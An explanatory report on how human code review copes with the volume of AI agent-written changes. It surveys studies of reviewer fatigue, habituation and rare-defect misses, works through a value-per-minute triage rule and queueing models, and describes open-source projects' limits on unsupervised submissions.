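The length of a reviewer's queue seems to matter much less than the size of the change. The models use the logarithms of both. If these are natural logarithms, going from one pending request to ten raises the chance of a missed bug by about three percentage points across Mozilla, and by about eight in the module where the effect was strongest. Making a change ten times larger, from the median of 34 lines to 340, raises it by about 23 points. Part of that increase comes from larger changes having more bugs to miss, rather than from reviewers paying less attention.

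Altogether, the models explained only 12% to 17% of the variation in which reviews missed bugs. The tracing method adds noise: in a hand-checked sample, 9% of the changes it traced bugs to involved only formatting, comments or blank lines. Mozilla's tracker also didn't separate bugs from feature requests, so some of the "missed bugs" weren't bugs. Busy reviewers may also receive the riskiest changes because they are the experts, and those changes would cause bugs more often even if the reviewers read every line. Including reviewers' experience in the models doesn't fully rule this out.

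Overload can also mean that some reviews never happen. *Modern Code Review Performance and Human Factors* summarises research on four other open-source projects, including Android and LibreOffice, where people with more outstanding reviews were less likely to accept new invitations. A study of completed reviews alone will miss this effect.

None of these field studies measures fatigue directly. Kononenko and colleagues counted pending requests, but a reviewer with thirty pending requests may be rested and have a long queue because they read slowly. A more direct test would compare the same person's first and tenth reviews of the day on changes of similar difficulty. Until someone runs that test, the claim that reviewers get worse as they do more reviews in a row depends on analogies with other work and on what reviewers say about themselves.

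### Habituation to a source that is usually right

People stop reacting to an alarm that keeps going off for nothing. Code reviewers would habituate in much the same way. Each agent-written change that turns out fine would give them a little less reason to look hard at the next, until they approve changes by reflex.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this in public GitHub projects that receive changes from agents such as GitHub's Copilot and Cognition's Devin. They analysed 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025, by the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes. They sorted the reviews into ten groups, from reviewers' earliest to their latest. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last, while the rate of requests for changes halved from 11.2% to 5.6%. (The remaining reviews left comments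 without a verdict, so a low approval rate doesn't mean reviewers rejected most changes.) Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

The rise of 14.5 points may overstate how much individual reviewers changed. Yu and colleagues seem to have grouped reviews by their number in each person's sequence. Someone with twelve reviews has no fiftieth, so the last group would come mostly from the heaviest reviewers, who may have been more approving all along. Comparing each person's earlier reviews with their later ones avoids this problem and still shows a clear shift, though less than half as large. The average approval rate rose from 30.5% to 36.6%, with 52% of reviewers becoming more approving and 28% less.

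Yu and colleagues also checked whether reviewers had become more lenient with everyone. They collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes in the same projects, many by the same reviewers. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agent-written changes and 37.8% of human-written ones. By June, the approval rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agent-written changes was about 10 points higher. General leniency would have raised both rates, so whatever changed seems specific to agents. They compared monthly averages because too few reviewers had reviewed enough agent-written changes in both periods to be tracked individually.

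The reviewers may have stopped paying attention, or they may have had good reason to trust the agents more. All four main agents received updates during 2025. If their code improved, a sensible reviewer would approve more of it and spend less effort on each change.

Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments (a correlation of −0.56). With justified trust, they argue, people would approve more but inspect just as deeply. This argument is weak because reviewers use comments to ask for changes, so anyone who approves more will almost automatically write fewer, and better code gives even a careful reader less to write about. The study doesn't include how long anyone spent reading. Its one timing measure, from the opening of a change to its review, rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that includes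 the time the change spent waiting.

They also argue that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, whereas the date should have been the better predictor if better agents were the cause. But each reviewer's experience increases with the date, and a median of 17 reviews per person is very little data for separating their effects. Experienced users may also learn which tasks an agent handles well and give it more of those. The typical agent-written change didn't get smaller over the period, which is some evidence that the tasks didn't get easier, though size is a rough guide to difficulty.

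Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the quality of the code, so their study shows that people approve agents' changes more readily as they gain experience but doesn't establish why. If a growing share of the approved changes had later caused trouble, habituation would be the better explanation, whereas a flat or falling share would make the extra trust look justified.

Yu and colleagues say that the practical result is the same whatever the reason, and they recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many of an agent's changes. But the reason matters a lot for triage. Rotation might help if reviewers are approving on reflex, but if their trust is justified, it takes changes away from the people who know the code best and uses scarce attention on work that didn't need it.

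### Missing defects because they are rare

An agent whose changes are nearly always sound creates another difficulty, even for reviewers who don't trust it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images of baggage for forbidden items. When the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%, the *miss rate* (the share of those bags that people wrongly passed as clear) rose fourfold. Later studies found this *prevalence effect* in trained radiologists and airport security officers too.

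The usual explanation is that people give up sooner. After a long run of empty images, a searcher needs less looking to feel sure that nothing is there, which *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes as a low "quitting threshold". Many misses happen because the searcher never looked at the right spot. Others happen because the searcher is so used to answering "nothing there" that they do it before they can stop themselves.

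The tendency to miss rare items is separate from tiredness. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The same players looked for both in the same game, so general fatigue can't easily explain the gap.

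Effort alone doesn't seem to fix it. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was short bursts in which targets were common and searchers were told whether they had been right, though it also caused more false alarms. The nearest equivalent in code review would be planting known defects, as some audits might.

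The result may carry over to code review, but the experiments used pictures. A screener can learn the shape of a knife in a suitcase, while a reviewer often has to work out that a line is wrong by reasoning about code elsewhere. Reviewers also discuss naming, design and tests rather than giving a single yes-or-no answer about one kind of target, which may keep them reading after a baggage screener would have moved on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the expert chooses to move on, unlike the signals in older vigilance research, which appeared briefly and vanished. A code change also stays on the screen, which favours the comparison.

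If Kononenko and colleagues are even roughly right about Mozilla, ordinary bugs are common enough that the prevalence effect shouldn't apply to them. Security holes and errors that destroy data are much rarer, and they are the defects organisations most want an expert to catch.

Even if the effect carries over in full, better agents wouldn't necessarily make software worse. In Wolfe's experiment, targets became fifty times rarer while the miss rate rose fourfold, so the number of missed targets per thousand bags fell by a factor of about twelve. But reviewers would become less valuable as a safeguard. An organisation that counts on people to catch the last few serious defects would be relying on them for a kind of search that people do badly.

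### What reviewers report about their own workload

The November 2026 study by Newman and colleagues gives the most detailed account of how overload feels to reviewers. Three of its four authors work at Microsoft, and Newman was an intern there, though the paper doesn't name the company it studied. Newman first interviewed 24 developers, most chosen because they reviewed unusually many changes. The team then based a survey on the themes from these interviews and emailed it to 28,130 people, of whom 2,590 responded. Some questions went to only a few hundred developers.

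The median respondent reviewed code for six to ten hours a week. Of those asked to compare code review now with review before AI-assisted coding, 56% said they felt more mentally drained by it (24% disagreed), 53% said they had less patience and focus for it (19% disagreed), and 56% said keeping up with the volume had become harder (22% said easier).

Respondents also thought their reviewing had suffered. About a third (35%) said that at least half the time they didn't review as thoroughly as they wanted, and 47% said this happened more often than before, while 19% said it happened less often. Pressure to review faster had increased for 42% and eased for 13%. One interviewee said that code authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". Respondents also reported seeing more changes that were too large (60%) and more code that was subtly incorrect (40%).

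The survey found some improvements. Descriptions that lacked the necessary context had become less common for 47% of respondents and more common for 20%, and authors were somewhat more likely to act on comments. Interviewees reported more repeated mistakes and less respect from authors, while the survey found the opposite. Newman and colleagues think this may be because the interviewees had heavier loads. If so, a survey of typical developers understates the problem for the few experts who do much of the reviewing.

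These findings are all self-reported. The survey didn't test anyone's attention or check whether drained reviewers missed more defects. Respondents were also recalling how review felt some time ago, before a change that many of them have strong opinions about. Only about 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and those who felt overloaded may have been more likely to respond, or less likely because they were too busy. The results are good evidence that many reviewers at this company feel worn down, but they can't show how much worse the reviews are.

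Interviewees also said they used to decide how closely to read a change partly by who had written it, and gave less scrutiny to colleagues whose code usually worked. When they can't tell how much of a change its author wrote or even read, that record is little help. One said that every change now needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's code.

Many reviewers have responded by doing their own triage. Newman and colleagues asked people which strategies they used to manage their attention and which of those were most helpful. They then used a statistical model to estimate each strategy's chance of being ranked first, given that people could rate only the strategies they had used.

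| Strategy | Share using it | Estimated chance of ranking first |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on selected parts of a change | 57% | 16% |
| Set aside more time for review | 34% | 16% |
| Review a smaller part of the codebase | 30% | 15% |
| Judge a change's risk to decide how closely to read it | 36% | 13% |
| Order the queue by importance, or by where they can add most | 40% | 11% |
| Glance at a change, then review it in depth, wait or skip it | 41% | 10% |
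| Leave out minor comments | 38% | 10% |
| Do related reviews together | 21% | 9% |

The margins of error overlap heavily, so the order shouldn't be taken too seriously. More importantly, the most common strategy is to read only part of a change closely. That may be a sensible use of limited time, but the approval covers the whole change, and nobody else can see which parts the reviewer didn't read closely. Each reviewer also chooses those parts using their own idea of what counts as risky. Only 17% had used or seen tools or processes that help decide which changes need review first.

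When asked what their team or organisation could do, respondents favoured measures that put more of the work on authors. In a separate question, 27% put self-review by the author before submission among their two most helpful measures, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context about the author's intent. Fewer chose better documentation of unwritten knowledge about the codebase (19%), encouragement from management to review code (16%), or a requirement that changes be ready before anyone requests a review (15%). Only 11% chose blocking changes above a certain size, but this may understate its value, since only 18% had used it or seen it used. Although 22% had seen meetings and messages about review culture, only 3% put them among the most helpful. These are opinions, and Newman and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the measures improve reviews.

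Newman and colleagues compared respondents' difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews against four measures of how much they used AI for review or saw its comments. None of the four was associated with less difficulty, and people who had used AI for review reported slightly more. The likely reason is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI for help, as some interviewees said they had. The tools could therefore be helping people who would otherwise be even further behind, but we can't tell from a one-off survey. Among respondents, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. But although 82% had already used it for review, keeping up had still become harder for most.

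## How to divide a fixed amount of review time

Suppose an organisation has a fixed number of expert minutes each week, too few to read every change properly, and wants to prevent as much harm as it can in that time. It can decide which changes to read first with simple arithmetic on four numbers about each change. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but even rough values show that reading the riskiest changes first is often a poor use of the time.

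### What a minute of review is worth

For a given change, let $p$ be the probability that it causes harm after merging if no expert reads it, and $L$ the size of the loss if it does. Let $d$ be the chance that an expert would catch the problem, and $c$ the number of minutes the review would take. Without a review, the expected loss is $p \times L$. A review prevents a share $d$ of that loss, so each minute of it is worth

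$$\frac{p \times L \times d}{c}$$

The organisation should review changes in descending order of this figure until the minutes run out. Computer scientists call this kind of choice a *knapsack problem*, after a hiker choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag. This order isn't always the best one, because a long review near the cut-off may not fit into the time left. But the value lost is never more than the value of that one review, which hardly matters when there is time for a hundred.

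Here are five changes at an online shop, with invented figures:

| Change | $p$ | $L$ | $d$ | $c$ (minutes) | Expected loss prevented | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete customer records that look unused | 1% | $500,000 | 50% | 30 | $2,500 | $83 |
| New rule for refunds | 5% | $20,000 | 60% | 15 | $600 | $40 |
| Redesigned search page | 30% | $2,000 | 50% | 60 | $300 | $5 |
| Rewritten code for handling simultaneous orders | 20% | $10,000 | 5% | 60 | $100 | $1.70 |
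| Reworded help page | 2% | $100 | 90% | 2 | $1.80 | $0.90 |

The search page is the riskiest change, so a team that sorted by risk would spend its first hour on it and prevent an expected loss of $300. An expert could instead review the deletion and the refund rule in 45 minutes and prevent an expected loss of $3,100.

The deletion comes first even though it is 99% likely to be fine. If the search page breaks, the team can revert the change within an hour and lose only that hour's sales. Reverting the deletion would bring back the old code but not the deleted records. Payments to the wrong account and leaked passwords are similarly hard to undo. A change to code that 200 other programs use can also have a very large $L$, because one mistake affects all of them. A small $p$ isn't a good reason to skip reviewing changes like these.

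The code for simultaneous orders ranks low for a different reason. Its faults appear only under heavy traffic, and an expert is unlikely to spot them by reading. The team would do better to run the code under simulated traffic. A low rank means only that an expert's reading would do little to reduce the risk, so the change may still be unsafe to merge.

The last column can also be used to work out what extra review time is worth. If the experts run out of time at changes where each minute of review prevents about $5 in losses, one more hour would prevent about $300. An organisation that could buy an expert hour for less than that has set its review budget too low.

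Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) similarly argued in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* that in medicine, people should get the cases where their effort helps most. They tested this on photographs used to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by high blood sugar. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the cases, and an algorithm alone on about 4%. When the algorithm took some of the cases and the doctors' effort went to the rest, the error rate fell to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, so having doctors review those wasted their time. The time saved let more doctors look at each of the remaining images.

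Raghu and colleagues also let the human error rate depend on effort. In code review, $d$ and $c are linked in the same way, since an expert who reads for longer usually finds more, though with diminishing returns. Time is then divided best when the last minute spent on each change prevents the same expected loss. If another minute on the refund rule would prevent more loss than another minute on the deletion, the expert should move time from the deletion to the refund rule.

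### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative too. An organisation receives 1,000 changes a week, of which 10 are harmful, and has 50 hours (3,000 minutes) of expert time. If it divides the time equally, each change gets 3 minutes. At the 400 to 500 lines an hour that SmartBear recommends, a reviewer can read 20 to 25 lines in that time.

Now suppose the organisation has a *risk score*, a number estimating how likely each change is to cause harm after merging. The 10% of changes with the highest scores include 60% of the harmful ones. This 60% is the score's *recall at a review budget* of 10%. The experts can spend 30 minutes on each of these 100 changes, which include 6 of the 10 harmful ones, but they don't read the other 900, which include the remaining 4.

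Whether this is an improvement depends on $d$, the chance that a 3-minute review catches a harmful change. If a 30-minute review catches a harmful change half the time, the experts catch 3 of the 6. The table compares this result with equal treatment for different values of $d$.

| Chance that a 3-minute review catches a harmful change | Caught with 3 minutes for every change | Caught with 30 minutes for the top 100 |
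|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 3 |
| 10% | 1 | 3 |
| 30% | 3 | 3 |
| 40% | 4 | 3 |

With a recall of 60%, triage gives the long review to 60% of the harmful changes, while equal treatment gives all of them the short review. The two policies therefore catch the same number of harmful changes when the short review is 60% as effective as the long one, and triage catches more when the short review is less effective than that. That seems likely for faults that reviewers need knowledge of the surrounding code to spot, but less likely for a plainly visible password, which an expert might notice in seconds.

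Triage may also raise $d$ a little. Harmful changes make up 1% of the whole stream but 6% of the flagged group, and experts may miss them more often when they are rarer, as people do with targets in baggage-screening experiments. However, 94 of the 100 flagged changes are still harmless, and experts who resent reviewing them may begin to ignore the score.

Experts can't catch the 4 harmful changes they never see, so spending longer on the flagged changes can raise the number caught from 3 to at most 6. To catch more than 6, the organisation needs a better score, more expert time, or some way to review more changes in less depth.

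Suppose the number of changes doubles to 2,000, with 20 harmful, while expert time stays at 50 hours. The experts could still read 100 changes, now the top 5%, for 30 minutes each. If recall at 5% is 40%, those changes include 8 harmful ones, and the experts catch 4 of them. They could instead read the top 10%, or 200 changes, for 15 minutes each. Those include 12 harmful changes, and if a 15-minute review catches 35% of them, the experts again catch about 4.

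The experts catch one more harmful change, but the number they don't catch rises from 7 to 16. Even a score that put all 20 harmful changes into the group of 100 would leave 10 uncaught, because the experts catch only half of the harmful changes they read. The organisation would need 100 expert hours to restore the original 30% catch rate with the same score and the same depth of review.

The number of changes could more than double. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that GitHub recorded about one billion commits (saved edits, one or more of which make up a change) in 2025. By early April 2026 it was processing 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Most of these commits would never need an expert, so the figure is a poor measure of the load on any one team, but it suggests that a review budget set last year may already be out of date.

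### Counting the cost of reading

The example assumed that every flagged change takes 30 minutes to review. In practice, the changes a risk score flags are often large, since more code gives more chances for a mistake. The top 10% of changes might contain half of all the changed lines, in which case the experts would run out of time long before they finished the list.

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, Kamei, Shihab and colleagues (2013) trained models to predict which changes would introduce defects in six open-source and five commercial projects, with over 250,000 changes in total. The models did fairly well by the usual measures. They identified 64% of the defective changes on average, and about a third of the changes they flagged were defective.

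Kamei and colleagues then used *effort-aware evaluation*, which measures how many defective changes a reviewer would find with a limited amount of work. They measured work in lines added or deleted, and set the budget at 20% of all changed lines. Reading changes in random order would find about 20% of the defective ones. Reading them in order of predicted risk found only 5% in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, because a few enormous changes used up the budget.

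A second set of models predicted risk divided by the number of changed lines, which is the ranking rule without $L$ and $d$. Reading changes in that order found 28% of the defective changes in the open-source projects and 43% in the commercial ones, or 35% overall. The models did poorly on some projects, and in Mozilla they did worse than a random order. In nine of the eleven projects, the first 10% of the effort gave the best return, which suggests that even a little review time can be worthwhile if reviewers use it well.

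Researchers still use this measure. *KG-Commit* (2026), which presents a defect prediction method, reports the share of bug-inducing changes found within the top 20% of changed lines.

Dividing by lines also has a flaw, because it assumes that tiny changes take almost no time to review. Other researchers had found that an even simpler rule, starting with changes to the smallest files, caught more defective changes than Kamei's models did for the same number of lines. In *Supervised vs Unsupervised Models*, Huang, Xia and Lo (2017) repeated the comparison on the six open-source projects. The simple rule caught 43% of the defective changes, compared with 31% for Kamei's method, because reviewers had to open 516 changes instead of 223. With the simple rule, reviewers went through an average of 70 false alarms before reaching the first defective change, compared with about 4 with Kamei's method.

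Few experts would keep using a list that began with 70 harmless changes. They would also have to recall a different part of the codebase for each change, and counting lines leaves out that time. Suppose recalling the code takes 5 minutes and reviewing it takes another minute for every eight lines. A 200-line change then takes 30 minutes and a one-line change just over 5. The larger change takes about six times as long, whereas counting lines would suggest 200 times.

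Huang and colleagues proposed a fix that doesn't require estimating this fixed overhead. Their method selects the changes that a model gives a more than 50% chance of being defective, then sorts only those from smallest to largest. It found 46% of the defective changes within the same budget of lines, and reviewers opened about as many changes as with Kamei's method. This reduced the problem, but the list still began with about 15 false alarms on average.

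An organisation could also predict $c$ directly. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) used simple features such as file types and size to predict which of 33,707 agent-written changes would take the most effort to review. The 20% of changes the model flagged included 69% of the high-effort ones. This is again recall at a review budget, but for high-effort changes rather than harmful ones. A high $c$ moves a change down the queue but doesn't make it safer to merge. When a change is both dangerous and very slow to review, it may be sensible to send it back to its author.

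The ranking rule also requires a more accurate risk score than sorting by risk does. If a team sorts only by $p$, the scores can be far from the true probabilities as long as they put the changes in the right order. Once the team multiplies by $L$, the values matter too. Suppose one change has a 2% chance of causing a $100,000 loss and another has a 10% chance of causing a $10,000 loss. The first has the higher expected loss, $2,000 compared with $1,000. A score that reports 2% and 40% still has the two risks in the right order, but it puts the second change's expected loss at $4,000, twice that of the first.

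A score is *well calibrated* if its probabilities match how often harm occurs. Shahini, Bartel and Pohl (2025), in *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction*, tested three defect-prediction models on data from two open-source projects. They grouped predictions by stated probability and measured the average gap between that probability and the actual defect rate. The gap ranged from 2% to 35%, and a simple statistical correction reduced it substantially for the two worst models. The simplest model, which relies mainly on the number of added lines, was the best calibrated before correction. Teams that want to use the full rule should therefore check calibration before they pick a model for its accuracy.

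$L$ may be the hardest of the four numbers to estimate. Kamei and colleagues gave every defect the same weight, partly because people who report bugs assign severity inconsistently. A team could instead sort changes into a few broad classes, for example with losses of about $1,000, $30,000 and $1 million. These values are far enough apart that considerable error within each class would not change the ranking much. A team could also predict only one serious kind of harm. Tran and colleagues studied models that rank changes by their chance of introducing a security hole, which in effect sets $L$ to zero for everything else. They also tested whether the models could identify the suspicious lines, which would help an expert by lowering $c$ and perhaps raising $d$.

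### Why delays grow quickly near capacity

So far, we have assumed that experts get a fixed list of changes each week and stop when their time runs out. Many organisations instead require an expert's approval before certain changes can merge, so any of these changes the experts don't reach stay in a queue.

The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, changes that arrive at random, and reviews that vary randomly in length. MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue* gives the results. If the reviewer can handle $\mu$ changes a week and $\lambda$ arrive, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is

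$$\frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

weeks, and the average number of changes waiting or under review is $\lambda / (\mu - \lambda)$. With a capacity of 100 changes a week and a 40-hour working week, this gives:

| Arrivals per week | Average time to finish | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 hours | 4 |
| 90 | 4 hours | 9 |
| 95 | 8 hours | 19 |
| 99 | 40 hours | 99 |
| 100 | no stable value | no stable value |

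Going from 80 arrivals a week to 95 is an increase of only 19%, but it quadruples the delay because the flow of work is uneven. In a quiet hour the reviewer runs out of changes, and they can't save that spare time for the next busy one. A reviewer with plenty of slack soon clears the backlog from a busy spell, but one with little slack is still clearing it when the next busy spell starts. At 100 arrivals a week there is no slack, and the backlog has no stable size. Above 100, it grows by roughly the excess every week.

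Real teams have several reviewers, who don't take changes strictly in order, so the exact times will differ, but waits still rise steeply near capacity. Agents could make this worse by submitting many changes at once. Moving important changes to the front shortens their wait but lengthens it for the others. *Little's law* is a more robust result: the average number of items in a system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends there. If a team usually has 60 changes open for review and receives 30 a week, its changes take two weeks on average, even if its dashboard shows a different typical review time.

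In the worked example, 100 flagged changes a week at 30 minutes each use all 50 expert hours, so the backlog would keep growing if every flagged change had to wait for an expert. The organisation could flag about 80 a week and accept that experts will sometimes have nothing urgent to read. Or it could keep flagging 100 and let the lowest-ranked ones go without expert review in busy weeks. The company that He and colleagues studied did something like the second on a large scale.

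A third response is to ask experts to review more changes a week, but this can backfire because $d$ may fall as the load rises. Suppose 6% of flagged changes are harmful. An expert team with a very light load has an 80% chance of catching each harmful change it reads, and each additional review per week lowers that chance by half a percentage point. The team then catches 1.8 harmful changes a week with 60 reviews, 1.9 with 80, 1.8 with 100 and 1.4 with 120, so adding reviews beyond about 80 a week reduces the number it catches.

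In general, the number caught starts to fall once a 1% increase in reviews lowers $d$ by more than 1%. The slope used here is invented, and the evidence from Mozilla suggests that queue length alone has a weaker effect. But if the team's hours are fixed, more reviews also mean fewer minutes for each, which lowers $d$ even when nobody is tired.

### Adjusting to the length of the queue

A fixed cut-off such as "an expert reads every change with a score above 0.3" doesn't account for how busy the experts are. They could read more in a quiet week, and the queue grows in a busy one. Researchers have studied this problem as *learning to defer*, in which software handles some cases and passes the rest to people. Most early studies assumed that people were always available, but more recent ones limit their time.

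Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied software that can keep a social media post, remove it or send it to a human reviewer. Their rule sends a post to a reviewer only if the expected loss from deciding without one exceeds the delay that the review would cause for other posts. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so a post needs a higher expected loss to be sent for review when the queue is longer. They proved that the rule comes close to the best achievable result even when arrivals and staffing vary, and in simulations it did much better than rules that ignored the queue.

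In their setting, software can automatically remove a post that is almost certainly harmful, so human time is most valuable when the right decision is unclear. Similarly, if a code change is almost certain to break something, the organisation can return it to the author automatically, and an expert's reading adds little. The formula $p \times L \times d / c$ would rank such a change near the top, but that ranking is right only if the alternative to review is merging.

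*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out the best cut-off for when a language model should pass a question to an expert instead of answering it. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a wrong answer and 20 for passing a question on, which covers the expert's time and the delay to later questions. The system should then pass on any question that the model has less than an 80% chance of getting right. If a long backlog raises the penalty for passing on a question to 50, the cut-off drops to 50%. In the paper's experiments with mathematics and medical questions, taking the queue into account made a large difference when experts were slow, but none when they could finish each question before the next arrived.

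Other versions account for differences in accuracy between experts, or in one expert's accuracy over the day. Choosing the best person for each case separately can fail badly, because one outstanding expert would get every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) limits each expert's workload and assigns a whole batch of cases together. In fraud-detection tests with nine simulated analysts, this reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how people's accuracy changes with the number of cases they have already handled, and sets upper and lower limits on their workload.

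None of these methods was tested on code review, and some of their assumptions fit it poorly. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, but code reviewers miss many problems. The methods also need a steady supply of cases with known answers, but a codebase may have only a few serious incidents a year. An organisation can still use the main idea without the mathematics by raising its cut-off for expert review when the queue is long and lowering it when experts have time to spare.

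### What the rule leaves out

The ranking rule takes $p$ and $d$ as given, but the organisation has to estimate them, partly from the reviews themselves. In the model that Saketos and colleagues use, the system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert checks it. If the system overestimates its accuracy on some kind of question, it stops sending those questions to experts and so never gets the feedback that would correct the error. Their method avoids this by assuming the worst about any kind of question with little data, so more of those questions go to experts until there is enough evidence.

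Some unreviewed bad changes cause incidents that engineers can trace, but subtler harm may never be noticed. An organisation that always follows the rule could therefore keep giving low scores to the changes it understands least. The formula counts only the harm that today's review prevents, so by that measure reading a few of these changes would look wasteful.

The formula also leaves out the knowledge of the code that experts gain by reviewing it. If they stop reading a part of the codebase because its changes score low, $c$ will rise and $d$ will fall there, and the organisation may only notice when something urgent comes up. One could add a term for this knowledge to the value of a review, but I know of no good way to measure it.

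Authors who know that experts read only the top 10% of changes may take less care with the rest. In the worked example, triage lets 7 of 10 harmful changes through, while equal treatment lets 9 through if a 3-minute review catches 10% of them. If authors' carelessness raised the number of harmful changes from 10 to 13, triage would let 9.1 through and lose its advantage.

Authors can also change what they submit. If experts read every change with $p$ above some threshold, an author can split a risky change into pieces that each fall below it. Ranking by value per minute is less vulnerable to this, because halving a change roughly halves both $p$ and $c$ and leaves the ratio about the same. Splitting still lowers the pieces' rank somewhat, because a reviewer needs some fixed time to get oriented in each one. The rule also scores each piece separately, so it can miss damage that two changes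 cause only in combination.

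## Screening and limiting changes before they reach reviewers

A ranking rule divides review time among the changes already in the queue. An organisation can also control what joins the queue by capping submissions, asking authors for evidence, or turning some changes away before an expert opens them. Small cuts in the number of incoming changes help most when reviewers are close to their limit, because waits grow steeply at that point.

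### Why submitting is cheaper than judging

An outsider who wanted to fix a bug in an open-source project used to have to learn some of the code first. That limited how many changes people sent and gave the project's maintainers, who decide what to accept, some reason to think the author was serious. Now anyone can prompt a coding agent in a minute or two, and a maintainer may spend an hour reviewing the tidy-looking result before finding that it fixes a problem nobody has.

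Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, describe this "asymmetric effort" as typical of *AI slop*, low-quality content that people produce in bulk with AI. They see a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains by using a shared resource, here reviewers' time, and together they exhaust it. In January 2026, the curl project, which makes a tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security holes because unfounded AI-generated reports took too long to check. The share of valid reports had fallen from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty, according to *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026).

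The programmer Armin Ronacher argues in *The Final Bottleneck* that when submissions keep growing faster than reviewers can handle them, a project must restrict what comes in to keep working. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had more than 2,500 open changes when he wrote. The Pi project, by contrast, automatically closes changes from anyone its maintainers don't already trust.

### What projects require from authors

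*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 AI policies from popular open-source projects and organisations. Only 15% forbid AI-written code, while 83% allow or encourage it, usually with conditions. About two-thirds require substantial work from a person, such as testing the code and being able to explain it.

Hora and colleagues also counted 188 countermeasures against slop. Closing changes after little or no review came up 91 times, banning people 39 times, and refusing changes from unsupervised agents 26 times. Requiring approval in advance came up only six times, and capping the number of changes three times. These figures cover what projects wrote down, which may differ from what they do.

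A cap on changes per person makes contributors choose which of theirs matter most, but it limits only people who send many. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) covers 1,786 changes that people in 76 popular projects had marked as slop by July 2026. The changes came from 1,074 authors, most of whom had sent just one, and a cap per person does little to prevent such single submissions. An organisation that runs its own agents can cap the total instead, as Meta does with daily limits for each source of automated changes.

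Reviewers most often look for proof that a change has been tested. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had reviewed code, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes. Two-thirds said they want the tests to pass before they start reviewing an AI-written change, and 57% said they want a clear description of its purpose.

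Passing tests wasn't enough for many respondents, though. 52% would probably accept, without further explanation, a human-written change that reorganises code without altering what it does and has passed its tests, compared with 20% if AI had written it. The human version always came first in the questionnaire, and the AI version put more stress on human explanation, so the gap probably overstates the effect of authorship. Of the 171 respondents who proposed a usable team rule, a third wanted evidence suited to the change, such as a benchmark for a claimed speed-up or a plan for undoing a database change.

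Some projects require an agreed *issue*, an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests, before a contributor submits a change. The maintainers of Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, ask people to get the team's approval in an issue before submitting a significant change. Reading a paragraph about a planned feature takes far less time than reading a thousand lines that implement it. The approval matters more than the link to an issue, because two-thirds of the slop that Raskin and colleagues examined had such a link, and some contributors had picked issues that belonged to someone else or that the maintainers were still debating.

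Size limits are easy to check automatically, and they protect reviewers from changes too big to follow. But they would have stopped little of this slop, because the median change altered 37 lines in two files. Authors can also split a large change to get under the limit. Some necessary changes are large, such as renaming something used throughout a codebase, so *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* suggests exceptions for changes linked to an issue.

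Closing a change takes the maintainer the least time. In the slop dataset, 98% of the changes were closed without merging, half of them within about six hours, and maintainers did about 90% of the closing. Some projects allow for mistakes by maintainers. At Vitest, a testing tool, maintainers label a suspicious change "maybe automated", and it closes after three days unless a real person responds, which a genuine author can do in a minute.

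### Apache DataFusion and Bloomberg's Pomona

Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for running database queries. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, published on 1 December, he reports that the project's open changes rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts sending their first change each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 changes in under three hours. DataFusion asks contributors to review their own changes before submitting them, but Lamb thinks most of the new changes came from short prompts with little human checking.

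After a community discussion, the project limited contributors without write access to three open changes at a time, not counting drafts. It told agents to submit changes only under meaningful human oversight and began closing unsupervised changes faster. Lamb used a script to find people who submitted many changes, and he closed their changes if they ignored review comments or replied with unedited agent output. The project also moved its automated tests to contributors' own copies of the code, where the tests use the contributors' computing time allowance.

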